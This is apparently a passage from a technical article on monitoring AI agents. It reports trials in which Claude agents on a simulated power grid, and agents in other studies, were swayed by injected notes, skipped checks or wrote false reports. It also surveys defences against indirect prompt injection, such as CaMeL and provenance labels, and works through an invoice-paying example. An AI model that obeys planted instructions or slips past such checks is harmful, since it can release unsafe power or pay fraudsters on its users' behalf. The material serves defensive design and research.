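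For a designer, 20% is a better guide than the 3% in the table, because a real attacker may know about the smart-meter check. The worst case could be higher than 20%, since Xia searched only a fixed set of attacks. Before the development run, Xia forecast that at least 90% of the remaining attacks would change the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% did.

### When the records are wrong

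Most local grids carry power on three sets of wires, called phases, each with its own voltage. If the records list a solar system on the wrong phase, the model predicts a voltage rise on the wrong phase. When the records contained such errors, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests.

The trial release, which Xia calls a bounded probe, is meant to catch wrong records. The gate releases half of the requested power and compares the change at the meters with the model's prediction. If the model predicts a rise of 0.75 percentage points and the meters show 1.2, the model is probably wrong. A constant meter error doesn't affect the comparison, because it shifts the readings before and after the release equally. The gate releases a quarter instead if releasing half would be too risky with a real rise 1.5 times the predicted one.

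With wrong phase records, the anchored check alone approved 28% of unsafe requests, the probe alone 21%, and the two together 12%. The smart meters were less independent here than under attack, because the operator uses the same records to know which phase each meter is on. The probe was also less reliable when it could release only a quarter of the power, because the unexpected part of the rise was then hard to distinguish from meter noise.

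The residual tests caught the largest errors. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, the ordinary gate approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected every safe one and would keep rejecting them until someone corrected the records.

### What the agents did without a gate

Xia tested three of Anthropic's Claude models as agents on the task: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Their tools let them run the estimator, simulate a request, read up to 12 smart meters and make one trial release. Each tool's output had a label stating its source. The agents could approve all or part of a request, reject it or refer it to a person.

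Xia expected the agents to fail like the ordinary gate when the solar data were false, because their tools showed the same estimate. But the agents read smart meters in 89–100% of episodes, and when the meters showed higher voltages than the estimate, they reduced the release, rejected it or referred it to a person. None of the 174 unsafe requests led to a violation, whereas a simple script that relied on the estimate caused a violation every time.

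The 174 requests come from only 29 physical cases, each run with two attacks and three models. Xia puts the highest plausible violation rate at 2.1%, assuming that all the requests are independent. If the outcome depends mainly on the physical case, the rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%, even though none of the 29 cases had a violation.

The agents' caution also reduced availability. With correct data, they released 68–76% of the power in safe requests, compared with 96% for the trusting script when Xia's gate checked its decisions.

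Other studies found agents less careful. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of data-analysis tools but left the source tables intact, so the agents could have checked the results against them. Success on 118 tasks fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent software. When the alterations continued, agents sometimes checked a result, received another false one and accepted it. Reading the same solar data again would likewise not help a gate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

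Several advantages could explain the difference. Xia's agents had a clearly separate set of meters, provenance labels and an obvious safety task, and they were newer than the Claude model that Tao and Yin tested. The result shows that capable agents can find false data when they have suitable tools, but not that agents usually check for it.

### The injected note and the rules in the prompt

Xia repeated the trials with a note in the request data that appeared to come from the company managing the solar systems and stated that verification was not required. Such a note is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads. With the note present, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests in full without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one, and Opus approved none.

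Xia concludes that the note stopped two of the three models from checking. This is overstated for Sonnet, which had read 12 meters before approving the request. All 12 were at the solar systems asking for more power, not where the model predicted the largest rise. Sonnet chose its evidence poorly, which a gate can prevent by choosing the meters itself.

Writing the checking rules into the prompt did not reliably help. When the solar data were false, no agent approved an unsafe request in full, but Opus partly approved one that ended 0.04% above the limit. The table shows how many of the 23 unsafe requests with wrong phase records led to violations.

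| Model | No gate | Rules in the prompt | Gate checks the agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Opus | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The differences between the first two columns could easily be due to chance. Disobedience cannot fully explain the failures, because a script that followed the written rules exactly caused six violations. Rules short enough for a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

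The last column shows the effect of applying the gate to decisions the agents had made without knowing about it. Across all trials without rules in the prompt, including those with the injected note, the gate prevented seven of eight violations and caused none. It reduced the power released in safe requests by at most 4 percentage points.

### Voluntary and mandatory checking

An enforced gate uses a better check than an unaided agent does, and the agent cannot skip it. To separate these effects, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the repaired gate as a tool. In the voluntary version, the grid carried out whatever the agent decided. In the mandatory version, it carried out an approval only if the tool had accepted the exact caps being approved. Each version had 298 episodes per model, including 164 with unsafe requests.

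| Agent | Used the checker when voluntary | Violations when voluntary | Violations when mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 93% | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet | 100% | 11 | 14 |
| Script that never uses the checker | 0% | 72 | 0 |

Making the check mandatory did not reduce the agents' violations, because they already used the checker almost every time. All but one of their violations came from releases that the checker had wrongly accepted, and the exception was a trial release that briefly exceeded the limit by 0.01%. The requirement stopped the script's violations only by blocking all its releases, because the script never asked for approval. Mandatory checking therefore protects against an agent that skips the check, but it cannot prevent violations that the checker fails to detect.

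Nearly all the wrong approvals involved wrong phase records, and wrong approvals were much more common after the smaller probe. Of the sets of caps that the checker accepted, 44 of 135 were unsafe after it released a quarter of the power, compared with one of 119 after it released half. A designer could prevent most of these violations by referring a request to a person when it allows only the smaller probe, but this would cause more interruptions.

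Having a checker may also have made the agents less careful. With wrong phase records, Haiku and Sonnet caused violations in 19 of 100 unsafe episodes when they could use the checker, compared with 5 of 46 in the earlier trials without a gate. The difference is too small to be conclusive, and the two sets of trials used different cases and tools.

### How far the results apply to a real grid

Xia worked alone and tested one simulated grid, at single moments rather than over time. All the requests near the limit arose in the same part of that grid. The agents came from one company, used tools that Xia had designed, and faced at most 50 cases in each condition of the first trials. The attackers adapted to the gates but not to the agents' own checks. The percentages could therefore be quite different elsewhere, but the ordinary gate failed for a reason that would apply to any gate that checks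 an action against the agent's own evidence.

A real operator would also have to establish that the smart meters are independent. In December 2025, attackers shut down a steam turbine at a Polish heating plant after getting in through a private mobile network. The network was set up to let any connected device communicate with any other, which CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes as common in Poland. Smart meters and solar systems that shared such a network would not be independent.

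Evidence that attackers would falsify solar data is weaker. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes attacks in the same month that cut communication between more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and the grid operator. The operator therefore lost readings instead of receiving false ones. Forescout (2025), the security company that found the 46 solar vulnerabilities mentioned earlier, says the manufacturers have fixed them all.

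Agents with this much authority over a grid are also still unusual. Utilities use AI for work such as forecasting demand and prioritising maintenance, but wider use is being held back by outputs nobody can audit, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it had acted. Provenance labels like those in Xia's tools would help utilities do this, whether or not they also make agents more careful. The Stormbreaker testbed could help settle whether they do, because it lets researchers change an agent's instructions or tools and measure the effect (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026).

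## Designing monitors for agents that read untrusted text

The gate on the power grid could check a request against predicted voltages because electricity follows known laws. Most language-model agents, however, work mainly with text such as emails, web pages and files. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to influence it by hiding an instruction there, as happened with the note in the grid trials. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives another example of this attack, which is called indirect prompt injection. A job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview, and the system does so.

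This works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, with no built-in boundary between the user's request and the document. Databases once had a similar flaw, which engineers can fix by sending commands and data separately. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also considers the problem unlikely to be fully solved.

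Course slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft Copilot send out files. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that looked like an ordinary work email about a restructuring and succeeded in half of the tests on ChatGPT. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Attackers who adapt to a defence have broken most published defences that depend on a model recognising or ignoring injected text.

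### The agent as a control loop

An agent's parts correspond roughly to those of the water tank.

| Water tank | Agent |
|---|---|
| Gauge readings | Documents, messages and tool outputs |
| Learned controller | Language model |
| Valve commands | Actions, such as sending an email or making a payment |
| Safety constraint | An outcome that must not happen, such as paying someone the company does not owe |
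| Safety monitor | A fixed rule or a second model that reviews each action |
| Fallback | Stopping, undoing the action or asking a person |

An injected instruction can change an agent's goal, whereas a false gauge reading only gives the tank's controller wrong information about the water. Whoever writes the instruction therefore has both powers of the channel attacker described earlier, who can falsify readings and influence the controller. If the monitor is a second language model that reads the same document, the instruction may redirect the monitor too.

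### Inputs, damage and effects

As with a learned controller, the designer can list the inputs an attacker can write to, but should also pair each input with the actions available to the agent while it reads that input. A malicious web page can do little to an agent that only summarises pages, but it can make an agent that also sends email leak private data. OpenAI analyses its own products this way, looking for combinations of untrusted content and risky actions. David C recommends a rule, proposed by other security specialists, that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes text from that party. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

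Undetected damage can also be measured for agents, but there is no residual from which to calculate a limit on that damage, so the limit has to come from the agent's permissions. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom some customers will deceive. If the payment software allows refunds of at most €50 per customer, each deception costs at most €50, however persuasive it is.

Counting successful attacks can hide how serious they are, so Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, scored the harm of the worst action in each attack from 0 to 10. In a simulation with a model entirely under the attacker's control, their strictest monitor let 23% of attacks succeed, but the average harm was 0.69, compared with 10 without a monitor. The scores depend on the tool used and ignore the content, so a false report about the pressure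 in a plant scores only 3, even though an operator might act on it.

For the same reason, a monitor should check what an action would do, not whether the text that prompted it looks suspicious. Aljumaily and colleagues tested this with two small open-weight models on 13 tasks. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
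| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Warning, with untrusted text marked | 42% | 40% |
| Marked text and a model that looks for injections | 10% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Strict rules for the details of each action | 9% | 22% |
| Only the actions that the user's task requires | 1% | 8% |

With the last defence, the models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the monitor blocked nearly all of them. Every successful attack came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a pressure report and the attacker wanted the report to be false. The larger model wrote the false report every time. Checking the action more strictly could not help, because the user had asked for a report. To catch the false report, someone would have had to compare it with the pressure gauge.

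The model that looked for injections did even better with the larger agent, stopping all 156 attacks. However, the attacks were fixed, so the result does not show how well the model would work against an attacker who adapted to it. The rule on permitted actions also raised the smaller agent's success on harmless tasks from 50% to 71%, because it blocked unauthorised actions that the agent took by mistake.

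### Stopping and asking a person

Software agents can also use a safe fallback, which is often simpler than one for a tank. The agent can hold the action and ask someone to approve it. But a person who receives too many requests may start approving them without reading carefully, and an attacker who controls the agent can make it keep sending requests.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests. After 22 independent requests, the chance that at least one has got through is

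1 − 0.9²² = 90%

Aljumaily and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where a reviewer was the only defence. An agent that kept asking got a severe action approved in every episode. When the software allowed one request per episode and automatically refused the rest, this happened in 17% of episodes. The figures depend on assumptions about the reviewer, but any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes needs such a limit, along with a fixed rule that blocks the worst actions before they reach the reviewer.

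### Why agreement between agents proves little

The most important lesson for agents is to use evidence that the attacker cannot write, because designers often ask one model to check another. Al-Eryani examined a proposal for mobile networks that scores each agent's trustworthiness by how well its reports match what the other agents expect, and found that a monitor has an attack budget of zero if it uses only the agents' messages and models of those agents.

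In a simulation, five agents read overlapping sets of channels and honestly reported what they inferred. The attack made their readings consistent but false. The monitor's trust score never fell below 0.48 for any agent, while the network left its safe set and reached 35 times the overload level. When Al-Eryani instead altered one agent's report, that agent's score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The monitor could therefore find an agent that disagreed with the others but not a group that shared the same false evidence.

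The result relies on the same assumptions as Al-Eryani's other theorems, such as a linear system and noise-free readings. The zero comes from the further assumption that the attacker might reach every source behind the messages. If three agents each read a separate gauge on the tank and only one gauge could be false, a monitor that took the median of their messages would still find the right level.

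Al-Eryani did not test language models reading documents, but the reasoning about shared sources applies to them. Three models that review the same forged email are like three displays connected to one gauge. Their agreement may show that none misread the email, but not that the email is true. Al-Eryani endorses the proposal's advice to connect at least one agent in each loop to hardware counters. For an office agent, the equivalent might be a bank's record of a payment or a database that the agent cannot edit.

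### Keeping instructions and data apart

Some defences use provenance to limit what untrusted text can do. They build on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and decides which actions to take. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, implements this pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in some messages and send him a reminder. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder to it. An instruction hidden in the messages cannot add a step, because the privileged model writes the program before the quarantined model reads the messages.

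The hidden text could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels before each action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids a payment if untrusted text supplied the recipient or the amount.

Labels also spread to anything computed from the labelled values. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, illustrate this with two documents. If A, B and C may read one, and B, C and D may read the other, the readers of a summary of both are

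{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

An agent that tried to email the summary to A would fail the check, whatever text had persuaded it to try.

### What provenance tracking costs

Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection with 97 user tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL reduces task completion more when the task itself depends on untrusted text. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran AgentDojo without any attacks, both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked 17 of the 97 tasks, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks.

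CaMeL protects one agent at a time, so an injection can still spread when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One fetched job applications from a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, so an injection in the database made the third agent email the applicants' data to an outsider.

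The researchers closed this gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data and passing the labels along. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacked tasks per model.

| Defence | Average attack success | Average change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | −21.6 points |
| CaMeL with labels passed between agents | 0.0% | −24.8 points |

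The last column comes from a separate test of industrial tasks without attacks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, using CaMeL in each agent lowered scores by 13.4 points, and passing the labels lowered them by less than one point more.

The averages also hide how much the security gain varied between models. Without any defence, attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of cases, against Fable 5 in 1.5% and against GPT-5.5 in none. On this test, the defence made the strongest models considerably less useful and added almost no measured security. The argument for using it with them is that its guarantee also covers attacks the test did not include. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect weak attacks.

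Kolluri and colleagues point out that comparing completed tasks is unfair if the undefended agent would need constant supervision in practice, so they measured how many tasks an agent could complete without asking for approval. With OpenAI's older o3-mini model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks this way. FIDES, an existing label-based system, raised this to 50%. Prudentia, the version Kolluri's team built, reached 59% by telling the agent the rules so that it could take them into account when planning.

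Prudentia can also prompt a person to approve a document instead of each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, one approval replaces ten. But if the person overlooks an injected sentence in the email, that sentence becomes trusted for everything the agent does next. The researchers assumed that reviewers would stop harmful actions and left the design of the approval screen to future work.

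Garby and colleagues (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus* that tracking protects only the parts of a system that it reaches, and that designers often relax it to keep the system usable. A reviewer should look at those exceptions first.

### The case against the analogy

A critic could reasonably object that an email is nothing like a water gauge. Water obeys physical laws, so someone who falsifies the gauge must also account for the flow meters. No such law connects the sentences in an email, so an invented story can be perfectly consistent and a true message can be unusual.

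Text also has no noise model. The tank's designer knows that a residual normally varies by 3 mm and can calculate a threshold that gives one false alarm a day. There is no comparable distribution for genuine invoices, so the designer of a text monitor cannot calculate a threshold in the same way. There is no agreed measure of distance between two texts either. Changing one digit of an account number redirects the whole payment, while rewriting every sentence of the invoice might change nothing that matters. The bounds on stealthy attacks assume that small false changes have small effects, so they do not apply to text.

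Finally, much of runtime assurance exists because a physical system cannot stop instantly. The tank keeps filling while its valve closes, so the designer needs a recoverable set and a trigger level. On this view, ordinary computer security offers better models than runtime assurance for an agent that can wait before sending a payment. David C treats the agent as a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them, and OpenAI treats it as an employee facing fraudsters.

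Most of this objection is right, and it rules out applying chi-squared thresholds, reachable sets or sparse-observability calculations to text. But the argument about indistinguishable states still applies, because it doesn't require a noise model or a distance measure. Suppose a supplier changes banks and emails the new account number, and in another case a fraudster sends exactly the same email. A monitor that reads only the email must treat both cases alike, so it either approves the fraudster's payment or blocks the supplier's. A phone call to the supplier could distinguish the two cases, but a better language model reading the same email could not.

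The records associated with a text often obey laws. A company should not pay for more goods than it received, just as a tank cannot gain more water than flowed in. The difference between two payments can also be measured in money, whereas it is unclear how to measure the distance between two invoices.

Stopping an agent is not always safe either. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an agent that responds to security alerts and may cause harm by failing to disconnect an infected computer. Their system checks the agent's plan before the agent starts, and can require some steps as well as forbid others. In a small test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, including one that left out the disconnection. A simplified version of CaMeL, which checks each action only when the agent attempts it, caught one of the seven. The researchers had chosen plans that CaMeL was not designed to catch, so the result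 reflects the systems' different purposes more than their quality.

The analogy is therefore useful for deciding where a monitor should get its evidence and what its tests should measure, but it is a poor source of formulas. The models from computer security lead to much the same design.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to read and pay invoices that arrive by email. The unacceptable outcome is a payment that the company does not owe, or one to the wrong account. The designer starts with the inputs.

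| Input | Who can write to it | What it should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice and email | Anyone with an email account | Which order to look up, and how much the sender is asking for |
| Second model's opinion of the invoice | Indirectly, anyone with an email account | Nothing by itself |
| Supplier register | Two finance employees | Bank account |
| Purchase orders | Purchasing staff | Price and quantity |
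| Delivery records | Warehouse staff | How much has arrived |
| Payment history | Payment system | How much the company has already paid |

The agent must not be able to edit the last four inputs. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the agent change the supplier's account in the register and then request a payment that matches the changed entry.

The monitor is a short program between the agent and the bank. It allows a payment only if the account is the one in the register and

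payment ≤ price × quantity received − amount already paid

For example, the company has ordered 40 pumps at €250 each, received 30 and paid €3,000. It can owe at most 30 × 250 − 3,000 = €4,500. An invoice then arrives for €9,800, with a new account number and a hidden note stating that the finance director has approved the change. The agent accepts the note and requests the payment. The monitor, which never reads the note, holds the payment because the account doesn't match and the amount is too high.

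A rule like CaMeL's would forbid even honest payments here, because the invoice supplies the recipient and the amount. The designer can avoid this by using the invoice mainly to find the order and taking the account from the register. A strict tracker may still label the account as untrusted, since untrusted text determined which record was opened. The designer must then make an exception for accounts that belong to an open order. Garby and colleagues say a reviewer must examine this kind of relaxation. It is acceptable here because the worst an outsider can do is select a different debt that is genuinely owed to another genuine supplier.

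The designer can now estimate the undetected damage for each attacker.

| Attacker | Worst undetected result |
|---|---|
| Outsider who can only send emails | The company pays a real debt early, up to €4,500 on this order |
| Warehouse employee who records a false delivery | The company pays €2,500 for ten pumps that have not arrived |
| Someone who can change the supplier register | Payments go to the attacker until someone notices |

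The last row needs a separate limit because the monitor relies on the register. If the company caps the agent's payments at €20,000 a day and compares the register with suppliers' confirmations every five days, the loss could reach €100,000. Comparing them daily would limit the loss to €20,000. When a supplier asks by email to change its account, an employee should call the phone number already on file. The same person may control both the email and the phone number given in it, so calling that number would repeat the shared-evidence failure that Xia found on the power grid.

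Holding a payment is a safe fallback only until the invoice is due. If a review takes up to three working days, the agent must refer doubtful invoices at least three working days before the deadline, much as the tank's monitor must act before the water reaches the limit. An attacker could also try to overwhelm the reviewers with fake invoices. At three minutes each, 500 of them would take 25 hours to review. The monitor should therefore automatically return any invoice without a matching order, and ask a person to review only those that match an order but fail another check.

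The company can test the monitor by replacing the agent with a script that requests payments with every kind of wrong account, amount and order number, so nobody has to write injected instructions. An evaluator then adds up the money that would have been wrongly paid out. A second run with several months of genuine invoices shows how many the monitor would have held, and how many of those a person could have cleared before they were due.
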